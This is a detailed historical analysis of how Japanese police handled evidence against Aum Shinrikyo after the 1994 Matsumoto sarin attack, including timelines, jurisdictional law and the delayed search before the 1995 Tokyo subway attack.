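The theory that the gas came from Kono's house also led detectives to ask what he had been doing, rather than who lived nearby and who might want to kill them. Three judges lived two buildings away from Kono, and one of them was in hospital. If an officer had asked each victim about enemies, the police could have heard about the Aum lawsuit in the first week. They seem to have made the connection in early August, more than a month after the attack.

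In July, while Nagano police were pursuing Kono, they were also tracing sales of the chemicals needed for sarin, and they did this well. Both lines of inquiry continued for months. Reporters told Kono that the police meant to arrest him on some other charge in September and again in November, and that detectives had a year-end slogan about not letting him eat his New Year's Eve noodles. The reporters may have been passing on gossip, but if they were right, parts of the force still wanted to arrest him after their colleagues had found much better evidence against Aum.

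The Japan Times (1998) reports that Yasuo Hayashi, an Aum member who took part in both sarin attacks, testified in 1998 that he had wanted the police to investigate the group fully after Matsumoto because he thought this would prevent further crimes. Hayashi was on trial himself and said he had been unable to rebel, so the claim suited his defence. But it is consistent with the leaders' behaviour in January 1995, when they destroyed most of their nerve agents because they feared a search.

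### The evidence that led to Aum

The table follows the other line of inquiry. Some of the sources give only approximate dates.

| Date in 1994 | Days after the attack | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 June | 1 | A prefectural laboratory finds sarin in pond water | Japan's Cabinet Office |
| Early July | About 7 | The authorities announce that the poison was sarin | Japan's Cabinet Office |
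| 9 July | 12 | Fumes spread near Aum's compound at Kamikuishiki | Senate staff |
| Late July to early August | 30 to 40 | Police trace chemical purchases to an Aum front company and learn of the judges' case | Schreiber; *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* |
| End of September | About 95 | The NPA hears of the fumes | *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* |
| 7 October | 102 | The NPA orders soil samples | *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* |
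| 16 November | 142 | The police laboratory reports its result | The Asahi Shimbun |

Aum had a possible motive because the judges were hearing a civil suit involving the group. On its own, this was a weak reason to suspect Aum, because judges hear many cases and angry litigants rarely try to kill them. The motive also seemed far out of proportion to the crime. The journalist Andrew Marshall suspected Aum, but in early 1995 he still wondered whether a group would commit mass murder to change the result of a civil suit, and why it would choose such an unpredictable method.

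Detectives listed the chemicals needed to make sarin and traced their sales, which led them to purchases by Aum. The purchases suggested that Aum might have been able to make sarin, but they proved little by themselves, because the chemicals were legal to buy and had legitimate industrial uses. However, Aum had bought them through a company that hid the group's name, and it had a lawsuit before judges who had just been poisoned with sarin. Probably few other buyers, if any, had such a lawsuit, so the purchases and the lawsuit together made Aum a far stronger suspect than either did alone. At about the same time, Kanagawa police found a mention of sarin in an Aum newsletter from before the attack. Kakimi says that this was when the NPA realised how dangerous Aum was.

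By then the police had already missed a chance at Kamikuishiki. On 9 July, less than a week after most people in Japan had first heard of sarin, a strong smell spread across the farmland around Aum's compound and plants died. The Senate staff write that police came to the scene but did not pursue the matter after Aum refused to let them in. Many industrial fumes kill plants, so the officers had no particular reason to suspect nerve gas. Still, plants had also turned brown around Kono's house, and his interrogators had found this suspicious enough to ask him about weedkiller.

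After being refused at the gate, officers should still have collected soil and dead leaves outside the compound that day, which required neither a warrant nor Aum's consent. In October, a Nagano officer dressed as a hiker looking for wild vegetables did take samples near the compound. The Cabinet Office study places the sampling beside a stream that ran past Satyan 7.

The July leak may also have deprived the police of some evidence. Aum dismantled the vehicle it had used in Matsumoto soon after the attack, and the Senate staff relay a suggestion that the group's leaders did so because the fumes had drawn the police to them. The police later recovered only parts of the vehicle.

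The laboratory result came 142 days after the attack, and 102 of those days passed before anyone ordered soil samples. The other 40 days, spent collecting and analyzing the samples, are easier to defend. Yuji Nakamura, a lawyer for Aum's victims, said in a conversation published by Japan's Ministry of Justice that the chemists could not have done the work without American help. In Nakamura's account, the toxicologist Anthony Tu put them in touch with the US Navy, which explained the method. Nakamura credits the Nagano police laboratory with the result, while The Asahi Shimbun and the Cabinet Office study credit the NPA's national institute. The national institute is more likely to have produced it, because the newspaper drew on Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation.

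### What the soil result proved

Sarin does not last long in damp soil because water breaks it down into other compounds. Some of these survive for much longer, and a chemist who finds one can infer that sarin was once there. The strength of the inference depends on the compound, since some form only from sarin, some form from several nerve agents, and a few might have a source unrelated to nerve agents.

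The accounts differ on what the laboratory found. The Asahi Shimbun calls it a breakdown product of sarin, while the Cabinet Office study names a compound it describes as a by-product of making sarin. A breakdown product shows that sarin had been in the soil, but not who made it or where. A by-product of manufacture would suggest that somebody had been making sarin nearby. The laboratory may have found both, and either would have been extraordinary in soil from beside a stream in a dairy-farming village.

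The result still left several questions open:

- **Who put it there.** The samples came from outside the buildings. Marshall heard a rumour that villagers had made the sarin themselves to incriminate Aum, and Aum was telling its members that enemies were spraying them with gas. Neither story was plausible, but a prosecutor would have had to answer them.
- **How much there was.** A trace in the ground could come from a laboratory spill or from a large plant.
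- **Whether any was left.** The compound could have been in the soil for weeks or months.
- **Whether it came from the same source as the Matsumoto sarin.** Two finds of the same rare poison in one summer suggest a common source, but showing this chemically would have required a comparison of impurities in samples from both places.

The result was still good evidence despite these gaps. It gave the police a physical trace pointing to Aum, in addition to the group's purchases of ingredients and its motive for attacking the judges. Most of the remaining questions could be answered only by a search, but the police went on weighing them for another four months. The Cabinet Office study reports that army intelligence also had information on the size of the operation. It had begun quietly collecting material on Aum after an army helicopter crew noticed a Soviet-made military helicopter at the compound.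 This material included a photograph of Satyan 7 that showed equipment typical of a large chemical plant.

Chemists had found evidence of sarin next to two suspects' properties, in the water of Kono's pond and in the soil at Kamikuishiki. The police treated the pond water as strong evidence against Kono, who could not have made the poison. They were much more careful with the soil, although it lay beside the property of Aum, which had bought the ingredients.

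### Warnings from outside the police

People outside the police had also connected Aum with sarin. The lawyers say they reported Asahara's sermons to the Kanagawa police in April 1994. If they did, the newsletter that the same force found that summer should not have surprised its officers.

From the autumn, anonymous letters blaming Aum for Matsumoto circulated among journalists. Nobody identified the writer or writers. According to Schreiber, they seemed to know chemistry and to have inside knowledge of the group, so one of them may have been a former member. One letter called Matsumoto an experiment and warned of a catastrophe if somebody released sarin in a closed space such as a crowded subway. Most anonymous letters about famous crimes are worthless, but the police could have compared these with what they already knew. By October they had traced the purchases and knew about the judges'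 case, which gave them reason to take an informed letter about Aum seriously and to look for its author among former members.

The American weapons specialist Kyle Olson published his warning in the February 1995 issue of the monthly *Marco Polo*, which went on sale on 17 January, the day of the Kobe earthquake. Olson argued that terrorists had used Matsumoto as a rehearsal and that the Tokyo subway was vulnerable to a gas attack. He was right on both points, but he gave no date and, according to the Senate staff, did not name the terrorists. Such a warning could not justify a search warrant, but it could have led the subway operators and Tokyo's hospitals to prepare, even without knowing who the attackers were.

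After Matsumoto, senior officers in the Tokyo Metropolitan Police Department told their equipment section to obtain protective suits in case of a similar attack in the capital. One of the section's officers recalls in a memoir published by the Public Security Intelligence Agency that 64 suits arrived on 18 March 1995, almost nine months after Matsumoto and two days before the subway attack. This complicates Katsuhiko Ikeda's later claim, which Fujita collected, that the police did not see chemical weapons as a realistic threat. Ikeda was in Osaka at the time, and some of his counterparts in Tokyo thought the threat realistic enough to buy protective suits.

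### Nerve agents mistaken for pesticide

The people who dealt with the first victims were understandably confused about the cause. Kono's doctor in Matsumoto initially suspected food poisoning, and hospital staff heard talk of a gas leak as more ambulances arrived. The doctors then noticed the patients' shrunken pupils and concluded that they had been poisoned by an organophosphate, a type of chemical found in many farm insecticides. They gave Kono atropine, which also works against sarin, so their failure to identify sarin made little difference to his treatment. His nausea eased after about three hours.

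The analyst at the prefectural laboratory who found sarin on 28 June could not accept that somebody had used a chemical weapon in Matsumoto, and sent the sample to a national institute for a second opinion. This caution was sensible because the laboratory had no reference sample of sarin. The national institute and the prefectural police laboratory both identified sarin, and the authorities announced the result about a week after the attack. The delay was reasonable given the need for certainty, but it allowed the theory about Kono to become established in the press before anyone could say that making the poison was far beyond a hobbyist's ability.

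The police had less excuse six months later. On 4 January 1995, Aum members attacked Hiroyuki Nagaoka, the chairman of the parents' association, with the nerve agent VX on a street in Minato ward, central Tokyo, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice. He survived. Nakamura says the local police first suggested that Nagaoka had tried to kill himself by drinking pesticide, because a test had detected Sumithion, a common insecticide. Nakamura does not explain how the test produced that result. VX and Sumithion block the same enzyme in the nervous system, so they cause similar symptoms and similar results on some blood tests, and a laboratory with no experience of VX is unlikely to test for it.

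This explains the laboratory's mistake better than it explains the suggestion of suicide. As Nakamura points out, Nagaoka lived in Minami-Aoyama, a fashionable part of the city where people have little use for farm chemicals. He was also one of Aum's best-known opponents, and three days earlier the Yomiuri Shimbun had reported on its front page that traces of sarin had been found near Aum's compound. An officer who put these facts together would have asked for a wider range of tests and treated the case as a possible attempted murder. As in Matsumoto, the police suspected a victim of Aum of causing his own poisoning. This was eight weeks before the Kariya abduction, which the MPD regarded as its first Aum case in Tokyo.

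## Combining evidence held by separate police forces

By the time Aum attacked Nagaoka in January 1995, police in Kanagawa, Nagano, Yamanashi and Miyazaki each held different evidence against the group. Rules on jurisdiction limited what each force could do, but less than former officials often suggest when they blame those rules.

### How territory limited each force

Article 36 of the Police Law of 1954 made each prefectural force responsible for its own prefecture, and Article 64 confined officers' powers to that area unless the law provided otherwise. An English text of the law, with later amendments, appears in *Police Legislation Model* (2011), a handbook from DCAF, a Geneva institute that works on police and military reform.

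One exception, in Article 61, allowed a force investigating a crime in its own area to use its powers elsewhere as far as the investigation required. It had to keep in close contact with the local police. The crime had to be connected with the force's territory, but the suspects and evidence could be anywhere in Japan. The Kanagawa police could therefore have asked a judge for a warrant to search Kamikuishiki, in Yamanashi, for evidence about the Sakamotos. In the 1990 land case, police searched Aum sites across the country, although the main offences concerned a village in Kumamoto.

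Article 60 addressed staff shortages by letting each prefecture's public safety commission, the civilian board that supervised its police, ask another force or the NPA for help. Officers sent to help had full powers in the prefecture that requested them, but worked under its commission's supervision. The article appears to have allowed Yamanashi to borrow detectives from Tokyo even if no one had committed a crime in Tokyo. Article 59 also obliged all the forces to cooperate.

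The NPA had limited formal power over the prefectural forces. Under Article 16, its head could "direct and supervise" them only on matters that the law assigned to the agency, such as training, communications, forensic science and coordination, and these did not include running a murder inquiry. The NPA's head could command local chiefs directly if the prime minister proclaimed a national emergency, but the proclamation had to state the area and outline the situation, which would have warned Aum. Parliament did not let the NPA assign responsibilities among forces in nationwide organised crime cases until after the subway attack.

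In practice, the NPA had considerable influence over the prefectural forces. It handled the office work of the national commission that appointed and dismissed their chiefs, and the most senior local officers were national civil servants. A chief who ignored a request from the NPA risked his career. In October 1994, the Nagano and Yamanashi forces collected soil together on the agency's instructions. The NPA's regional bureau for the prefectures around Tokyo covered Kanagawa, Nagano and Yamanashi, so one office was already responsible for coordinating the three forces with the most evidence.

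### Who knew what by the end of 1994

The review of *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* gives most of the dates when evidence reached the NPA. Schreiber describes the agency's later secret meetings with the prefectural forces but does not date them.

| Force | What it had | When it passed this on | What it added to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanagawa | The Sakamoto case, including the badge and the letter about a grave | The disappearance was public from November 1989; no clear date for the details | An opponent of Aum had vanished with his family |
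| Kanagawa | A reference to sarin in an Aum newsletter from before Matsumoto | To the NPA, around August 1994 | Aum had taken an interest in the poison before the attack |
| Nagano | A judge hearing a suit against Aum was among the Matsumoto casualties | To the NPA, early August 1994 | A motive |
| Nagano | An Aum front company had bought chemicals needed for sarin | To the NPA, early August 1994 | The means |
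| Yamanashi | Fumes at the compound on 9 July 1994, and Aum's refusal to let police in | Reached the NPA through Kanagawa, end of September | A possible place of manufacture |
| Yamanashi | The confinement of a nurse | No clear date | A reason to enter the same compound |
| Miyazaki | The abducted innkeeper's complaint, accepted in September 1994 | No clear date; Miyazaki police joined the plan for simultaneous searches | A living victim who could support a warrant |
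| NPA | The soil result of 16 November, and most of the evidence above | Discussed with other forces in secret meetings | Physical evidence of sarin near Aum's buildings |
| MPD | A 1991 tip about the Sakamoto murders, and Kaneko's inquiries after Matsumoto | No clear date | Possible leads in Tokyo, and the staff to follow them |

The evidence about the fumes reached the National Police Agency (NPA) late and indirectly. Yamanashi police were at the compound gate on 9 July, but the NPA heard about the dead plants almost twelve weeks later from the Kanagawa police, who had no responsibility for the village. The review does not explain how the Kanagawa police got the complaint. One likely source is the lawyers for Aum's victims, who had been giving their information to the Kanagawa police for years.

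If the Kanagawa, Yamanashi and Nagano police had shared their information, they might have suspected Aum within two weeks of the Matsumoto attack. The lawyers say they had already told Kanagawa police about Asahara's sermons on sarin. Yamanashi police knew of fumes and dead plants at an Aum compound, whose occupants would not let them in. Nagano police knew that judges were among the victims but had not yet noticed what case they were hearing. An officer who knew about the sermons and the fumes would have had an obvious reason to ask whether Aum had any dealings with the Matsumoto court.

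Combining this evidence was harder than it may sound. The forces also had files on gangs, other missing people and other strange smells, and no one could circulate everything. A detective in Yamanashi needed a reason to send a report about dead plants to Nagano, but there was one, because plants around Kono's house there had also been damaged.

The division between forces explains much less of the delay after early August. By then, the NPA knew about the judges, the chemical purchases and the newsletter, as well as the long-standing suspicion over the Sakamotos. It ordered the soil samples within about a week of hearing about the fumes, so it could coordinate two forces quickly when it chose to. Poor communication between prefectural forces, which lawyers who opposed Aum have mainly blamed for the late search, is a fair explanation for the period up to the summer of 1994, but by mid-November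 the NPA had most of the important evidence.

By the end of 1994, an Aum company was also known to have bought large quantities of PAM, a drug used to treat nerve-agent poisoning. Together with the chemicals on Nagano's list, the purchase suggested that Aum was handling nerve agents and protecting its own people. However, Aum was also telling its followers to expect a gas attack, and it might have bought the drug for that reason. It is unclear which authority learned of the purchase first.

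The study on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office counts six cases that could have supported a compulsory search by this time. Its author, who was not writing as a lawyer, thought there was still little legal basis for searching every Aum site. This was a real difficulty, because a warrant to look for a confined nurse, for example, would not necessarily have covered a publishing office in Tokyo. Several forces could have searched many more sites by obtaining separate warrants and using them on the same day. According to Schreiber, police from Kanagawa, Nagano, Miyazaki and other prefectures agreed at the secret meetings to carry out simultaneous searches of this kind.

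### Why the MPD stayed out

Kakimi and his colleagues at the NPA wanted many experienced Tokyo detectives for the investigation, but they believed only Nagano, Yamanashi and Kanagawa had jurisdiction over Aum. The MPD had roughly 40,000 officers, while Yamanashi had about 1,500. The searches of 22 March 1995 used some 3,000 police, twice Yamanashi's entire force. The NPA officials brought the MPD in after the Kariya abduction gave it a case in its own jurisdiction.

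This reasoning looks incomplete because Article 60 allowed police forces to lend each other officers. Forces often used it to share riot police for large events, and nothing in it excluded detectives. Lending detectives was harder in practice, since a murder investigation can occupy them for months with interviews and court work, while guarding a summit ends when the visitors go home. Tokyo's officers would also have worked under the supervision of a small rural prefecture, on an operation that could have embarrassed both forces if it failed. The NPA might have preferred a Tokyo case for these reasons, but none of them legally prevented it from using Article 60.

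Kazuo Kaneko headed the MPD's First Investigation Division, which handles murders and other violent crimes. After the Matsumoto attack he began looking into sarin, and this led him to Aum. In remarks quoted by Fujita, he said he worked secretly partly because the rules did not let the MPD investigate another force's case.

Kaneko's men could legally read publications and talk to people who were willing to help, but without a Tokyo case they had no obvious grounds for a warrant. Because they worked in secret, Nagano's detectives may not have known what they were doing. If so, the detectives could not compare Kaneko's findings with their own list of chemical purchases, and both forces risked repeating the same work. Fujita does not report what Kaneko found or whom he told, so it is hard to judge how much the secrecy hindered the investigation.

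A better reason for secrecy, which Kaneko does not give, is that six MPD officers were Aum followers, according to Kakimi's book. If they had heard that MPD detectives were investigating sarin, they could have warned Aum's leaders, who would have had time to destroy evidence. But this risk was a reason to limit the inquiry to a few trusted people, who could have included senior officers in Nagano and at the NPA.

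### Whether Tokyo already had a case

The MPD could have used the fumes in Koto ward in the summer of 1993 as the local crime it needed. Neighbours had complained of nausea and vomiting, and Japanese courts can treat making someone ill as the crime of injury, even if there is no wound. Prosecutors at the time had seven years to bring a charge, so the MPD could still have opened a case in late 1994. The ward still had its photographs and a sample of the fluid.

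A murder or terrorism case would have been hopeless, because nobody had died and nobody had identified the anthrax. An injury case would have been stronger, but police would have needed to link the residents' symptoms to the spraying and show that Aum knew the fluid could harm them. Asahara's agreement to stop did not prove either point, and the building was empty and Aum had cleaned it. A detective who came across the complaint in July 1993 could reasonably have left it to the environmental office.

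By late November 1994, the NPA had evidence of sarin near Aum's main compound, which should have made the same complaint look much more serious. If the MPD had asked the ward for its files, it could have had the fluid tested and interviewed the residents again. A positive test for anthrax would have caused great alarm, even though the strain was nearly harmless, and would have given the MPD a strong reason to ask a judge for a warrant to follow the equipment to Kamikuishiki. It is less certain that a judge would have granted one before the test result. All of this required someone in the MPD to know about the complaint, and Kaneko's claim to have had no information on Aum suggests that his division did not.

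Tokyo had more recent cases too. On 2 December 1994, Aum members used the nerve agent VX on Noboru Mizuno, an elderly man in Nakano ward who had helped people leave the group. A month later, they used it on Nagaoka in Minato ward. Both men survived, and both were known to oppose Aum. The MPD, the best-equipped force in the country, did not recognise either poisoning as an Aum crime at the time, and the unfamiliar weapon helped to keep the force out of the case. The territorial rule let the MPD investigate any suspected crime in Tokyo, even without proof that Aum was responsible.

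### What the security police and the PSIA were watching

Japanese detectives start with a crime and look for whoever committed it. A separate branch, the security police, watches organisations that may threaten the state. In the early 1990s it mainly watched radical left-wing groups, some of which planted bombs and fired home-made rockets, as well as the Communist Party, ultranationalists and supporters of North Korea. The Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA), part of the Justice Ministry rather than the police, watched much the same groups.

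Aum did not fit easily into either criminal investigation or security intelligence. Detectives in four prefectures each had a particular crime or complaint to investigate, and none was responsible for assessing the whole group. The security police could have done so, but they saw Aum as a strange religion that quarrelled with its neighbours. The Public Security Intelligence Agency was legally responsible for dealing with violence that had a political aim. Even if it had taken an interest in Aum's failed election campaign, its officers could not search premises or arrest anyone, so it would have depended on informants and on people willing to talk.

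There is little direct evidence of what the Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA) knew about Aum before March 1995. In the first part of their 2025 conversation with Nakamura, which the agency published, PSIA staff began their account of its work on Aum with the measures it took after the crimes. This omission proves little, because the agency might not want to publicize its failure even if it had followed Aum closely in 1994. But it fits the other signs that Aum had not been a priority.

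An Aum publication contained material that the security police would normally have taken seriously. Schreiber recalls that on 6 January 1995 the Israeli embassy's press officer showed him an Aum magazine with some 95 pages of attacks on Jews. In it, Aum declared war on a supposed "world shadow government" and listed enemies including the Emperor, the Crown Princess and two former prime ministers. A television presenter on the list later said that NHK took his name off his dressing-room door because of an assassination warning. Wild language in a magazine is weak evidence of a plan, and Tokyo bookshops sold plenty of similar conspiracy theories, but Aum had also bought the ingredients for sarin.

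The security police had become involved by mid-March. An unnamed official told the weekly *Shukan Shincho* that the NPA's Security Bureau and the MPD were gathering evidence against Aum. The official's remarks do not show when that work began or whether the security officers had seen all the detectives' evidence.

### What agencies in Australia and the United States knew

In September 1993, nine months before the Matsumoto attack, Asahara and a party of followers flew to Perth. Australian customs officers found undeclared chemicals in their luggage, including hydrochloric acid in containers labelled as soap. A court fined two members for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft. One of them, Tomomasa Nakagawa, had taken part in the Sakamoto murders.

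The party went on to Banjawarn, a sheep station about 800 kilometres north-east of Perth, where, as Schreiber notes, Aum tested sarin on sheep. Australian police found the evidence there only after the subway attack. The customs case alone gave them little reason to suspect a nerve agent, because hydrochloric acid is a common chemical. The case would have been more useful to Japanese detectives in August 1994, when they were tracing chemicals through an Aum front company. The false labels would have been another example of the group concealing what it bought or carried.

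American agencies had even less to contribute. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that Aum was trying to acquire sensitive technology in the United States, but concluded that US law enforcement and intelligence services had not fully appreciated the group's activities or intentions before March 1995. A senior law enforcement official told them that Aum was not "on our radar screen". This is plausible, given that Aum had attacked no Americans and the Japanese police had not publicly named it as a suspect. However, an agency that has missed a threat may prefer to say it knew nothing than explain why it did not act, and the staff withheld some of their sources.

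The investigative journalist David Kaplan has said that Japanese authorities angered American and Australian police by failing to share intelligence after the raids. His complaint does not show that either country had asked for information on Aum earlier, or that foreign agencies had a warning that Japan ignored.

### Nakamura's four obstacles

Yuji Nakamura, the lawyer for Aum's victims, gave his own explanation to PSIA staff in November 2025. In the part of their conversation published by Japan's Ministry of Justice, he said that four "walls" had prevented the police and the rest of the government from stopping Aum between the Sakamoto murders and the subway attack:

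- **Religion.** Officials remembered the prewar suppression of Omoto and did not want people to accuse them of religious persecution.
- **Territory.** Each police force had its own area.
- **Divisions within organisations.** Information could get stuck between departments of the same ministry, or even between sections of one department.
- **The unfamiliar weapon.** Local officers did not know how to deal with sarin or VX, and Japanese laboratories needed American help to analyse the traces.

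Nakamura suspects that Aum exploited the divisions between police territories and within organisations. The killers buried the Sakamotos in three prefectures, but they may only have wanted remote places, and the graves alone do not show that Aum understood how the police shared information. In several later attacks, Aum chose the place because its target was there.

His point about divisions within organisations is less familiar than the others, and the MPD is a good example. After Matsumoto, Kaneko's detectives were following evidence that led from sarin to Aum. Meanwhile, the force's security department was ordering its protective suits, and the equipment officer whose memoir the Public Security Intelligence Agency published knew almost nothing about Aum. He could order suits without knowing the suspect's name, but if the department's commanders did not know it either, they had no particular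 reason to hurry the order.

The PSIA staff replied that their agency also keeps information in separate compartments to prevent leaks, but that this must not stop the information from reaching another agency in time. The MPD faced the same conflict between secrecy and sharing in 1994, because some of its officers were Aum followers. If more detectives had seen the evidence, they might have connected it sooner, but one of the six followers might have been among them.

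Nakamura, who has fought Aum for more than thirty years, describes the obstacles to police action as four walls, partly to make clear that no supernatural power protected Asahara. But this description understates the officials' responsibility. By 16 November 1994, the NPA's chemists had identified traces of sarin, then an unfamiliar weapon, and the agency had gathered the main evidence from several forces' territories. The law let forces borrow officers from one another, and police had searched Aum before despite its religious status. The remaining obstacle was mostly the officials' own caution, which is closer to the "indecision" for which Kakimi blames himself.

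## Deciding when to search Aum's premises

On 16 November 1994 the police laboratory reported a trace of sarin in soil from beside Aum's compound. Aum attacked the Tokyo subway 124 days later, and police entered the compound two days after that. Takashi Kakimi, whose NPA bureau oversaw the investigation, has since given dates for the main police decisions in this period, and the court that tried Asahara separately established what Aum was doing in those weeks.

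### The 124 days

The table's police entries follow Kakimi's account in The Asahi Shimbun, and its Aum entries follow the judgment published by Courts of Japan.

| Day | Date | Police | Aum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 November | Laboratory reports the soil result | |
| 9 | 25 November | Criminal Affairs Bureau draws up a basic plan for searches | |
| 16 | 2 December | | Members injure Noboru Mizuno with VX in Tokyo |
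| 26 | 12 December | | Members attack a man with VX in Osaka; he dies on 22 December |
| 29 | 15 December | Senior officials judge a search premature | |
| 46 | 1 January | | After the Yomiuri report, Asahara orders members to destroy or hide chemicals |
| 49 | 4 January | | Members injure Hiroyuki Nagaoka with VX in Tokyo |
| 100 | 24 February | Bureau decides to search in early March | |
| 104 | 28 February | | Members abduct Kiyoshi Kariya |
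| 119 | 15 March | | Members leave a germ sprayer at Kasumigaseki station; it hurts nobody |
| 121 | 17 March | NPA and MPD effectively choose 22 March | |
| 122 | 18 March | | Asahara approves a sarin attack on the subway |
| 123 | 19 March | NPA and MPD disagree over the arrangements | Members make the sarin |
| 124 | 20 March | Kakimi intends to settle the date with the NPA's chief | Members release the sarin |

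Under the basic plan of 25 November, police would first search over the confinement of the nurse in Yamanashi, and later open a wider search over the case of the innkeeper from Miyazaki. The bureau wanted 600 investigators and allowed two to three months before the first search, which would have put it between late January and late February. So even the officials who wanted a search did not treat the soil result as an emergency.

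On 15 December Kakimi discussed the plan with NPA head Takaji Kunimatsu, the director of the NPA's Security Bureau and the chief of the First Investigation Division. After an hour they concluded that a search was premature because they did not yet fully understand the details. This reasoning was partly circular, since a search is one of the main ways police learn details. The Security Bureau's director therefore knew about the plan by mid-December, three months before the weekly *Shukan Shincho* reported that the bureau was gathering evidence against Aum.

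After the Yomiuri report of 1 January, some in the police wanted to search at once and others wanted more supporting evidence, according to the study on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office. An army instructor wrote the study and would have heard of this argument second-hand. On 17 January, an earthquake devastated Kobe and drew police from all over Japan. The Independent's *Failure to take prompt action blamed* put the death toll at about 5,500 that March. The earthquake may explain some of the delay in late January and February, but it cannot explain the earlier decision in December, and there was no agreed search date for it to disrupt.

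On 24 February the Criminal Affairs Bureau decided to carry out the basic plan in early March, now with about 3,000 investigators. Four days later Aum abducted Kariya, and early March passed without a search.

### The abduction of Kiyoshi Kariya

Kariya was 68 and managed a notary's office in Meguro. His younger sister had joined Aum for the yoga and had given it about 60 million yen by January 1995. Members pressed her to become a renunciant and hand over the rest of her property, including the building that housed the notary's office. On 24 February she left Aum's Tokyo headquarters and went into hiding, staying some of the time at her brother's home.

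According to the judgment, Asahara ordered followers to seize Kariya and question him under drugs about where his sister was. They pushed him into a van at about 4.30 on the afternoon of 28 February. Half an hour later his sister telephoned Aum to say she would not become a renunciant, but the kidnappers still did not know where she was and did not dare release him without new orders. Kariya died at Kamikuishiki at about eleven the next morning from the anaesthetic they had given him. To save him, police would have had to enter the compound within a day of the kidnapping.

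Aum's leaders soon learned that the police suspected them, because the Osaki police station called to ask whether the group knew anything about the abduction. Asahara scolded the kidnappers for letting people see them. On 16 March the Yomiuri Shimbun reported that police had seized the van and found fingerprints.

The MPD now had a case on its own territory. The review of *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* confirms that the search warrant named the crimes against Kariya. The warrant also let Tokyo detectives work in Yamanashi. Yamada, who led the search at Kamikuishiki, was deputy chief of the MPD's First Investigation Division, according to the Cult Education Institute's *30 years after sarin attack former police officer recalls arrest of Aum*.

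But bringing in the MPD probably also delayed the search. The MPD wanted to search Aum's Tokyo premises early, while the NPA insisted on searching them at the same time as Kamikuishiki and the other sites. They had still not agreed on the arrangements on the evening before the attack. They had effectively chosen 22 March, but Kakimi was still waiting to confirm the date with Kunimatsu, so it is slightly misleading to say that Aum struck two days before a scheduled search.

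### Testing the reasons for waiting

Kakimi's main explanation is that detectives lacked the evidence to arrest anyone for confining the nurse or the innkeeper. That may well be true, but Japanese judges can approve a search on weaker suspicion than an arrest requires, because the police are still looking for proof. The innkeeper could also describe what Aum had done to him.

Police could also have sought a warrant for a crime other than confinement. The day after the Matsumoto attack, a judge let them search Yoshiyuki Kono's house for evidence of murder, on much weaker grounds than they had against Aum by late November. The same judge would have found it hard to refuse a search at Kamikuishiki.

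A better reason to want arrests was that if police seized Aum's chemicals but left its leaders free, the leaders might retaliate with whatever they had hidden elsewhere. This is a serious argument for preparing arrests, but it did not stop police from searching in March while Asahara was still at large. They did not catch him until 16 May.

Japan had no law against sarin until April 1995, and outsiders find this reason the hardest to believe. A detective who found a flask of sarin while looking for a confined nurse could not have arrested its owner just for possessing it. Police would also have needed another warrant to seize the flask as evidence of a different crime, because a Japanese search warrant covers only evidence of the offence it names.

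Police could still use the existing charge of preparing for murder. The Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Sect Linked to Germ Weapons Plan* reports that they searched the compound on this charge soon after the subway attack. Intent to kill would have been difficult to prove from one flask but much easier to prove from Satyan 7, because Asahara had asked for a plant that could make 70 tonnes of sarin, far more than research would require. Prosecutors therefore had a usable charge if police found the plant, but officials could not be sure in December that a search would find it.

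Fujita quotes prosecutors on how they managed without a sarin law after the attack. The prosecutor-general told them to apply every available law. A senior Tokyo prosecutor described a series of arrests on minor charges that came close to breaking or evading the law, but he was confident that the public would approve. Officials could not have counted on public approval in December 1994, and using the same charges with more restraint would have been safer and easier to defend.

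According to the review of Kakimi's book, police decided that raiding the sarin plant would put officers' lives at risk. The danger was real, because nobody outside Aum knew how much sarin there was or where it was, and a frightened member could have opened a container. An MPD equipment officer recalls in his memoir for the Public Security Intelligence Agency that when he later went to search one of the buildings with army specialists, the follower who was supposed to witness the search refused to go in because it was too dangerous. But waiting shifted the risk to members of the public, who had no masks and did not know they needed them.

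Protective clothing was fairly easy to obtain. The MPD had spent almost nine months acquiring 64 suits, but the army already had plenty. One of the people who took 400 sets of masks and suits to the Asaka army base received the message calling him to work late on 17 March. At about ten on the morning of 19 March, 400 riot police arrived at the base, where they spent half a day learning how nerve agents work, how to detect them and how to put on the equipment. This was very little training, and 400 sets would not have equipped all 3,000 officers, but only those entering the most dangerous buildings needed them. If the NPA had asked the army for help in late November, it could probably have had a trained team by early December.

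The shortage of investigators is a weaker reason than it seems, because the number required kept changing. In November the bureau thought 600 investigators would be enough for its plan, and several prefectural forces could have supplied that many between them. By February it needed five times as many. The most likely explanation is that officials now wanted to search many more places on the same day, and they needed the MPD to do so.

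The wish to search every site at once is the best of these reasons. Aum had premises all over Japan, and its members could warn each other by telephone. Its intelligence section worked from houses and flats in Tokyo, so police who searched only Kamikuishiki would have missed some of the most dangerous people. But the sarin, the plant and most of the chemists were at Kamikuishiki. Searching only that compound would have lost some documents in other offices but had a good chance of finding the weapons. By insisting on searching all the sites together, the NPA gave up an earlier, smaller search that might have been enough.

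### From destroying sarin to using it

Publicity had already changed Aum's choice of weapon once. The court found that after the press reported that chemists had found sarin in Matsumoto, Asahara decided to stop using it for a while so that nobody would trace the attack to Aum. He turned to VX, which members could squirt on one person from a syringe. Around the end of December he told a follower that if about a hundred people died strangely, nobody would criticise the group any more, and suggested a quota of one a week. The man who died in Osaka had hardly any connection with Aum, but Asahara had decided that he was a police spy.

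Aum learned from the Yomiuri article of 1 January about the soil result, the suspected link with Matsumoto, and the police focus on how someone had bought the ingredients for sarin. Asahara expected a search, and members hid the equipment in Satyan 7 behind a large statue of the god Shiva. The Cabinet Office study says that the destruction and concealment continued until about the end of February, so a police search at any time in January would probably have caught Aum in the middle of it.

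Tomomasa Nakagawa, who destroyed most of the chemicals, kept one important ingredient of sarin. The court found that he hid it because it was troublesome to make and Aum could no longer use the plant, and that he told Hideo Murai about it. The Cabinet Office study instead describes it as material he had not managed to dispose of. The court's version is more convincing because it explains how Murai knew in March that Aum could make sarin again quickly.

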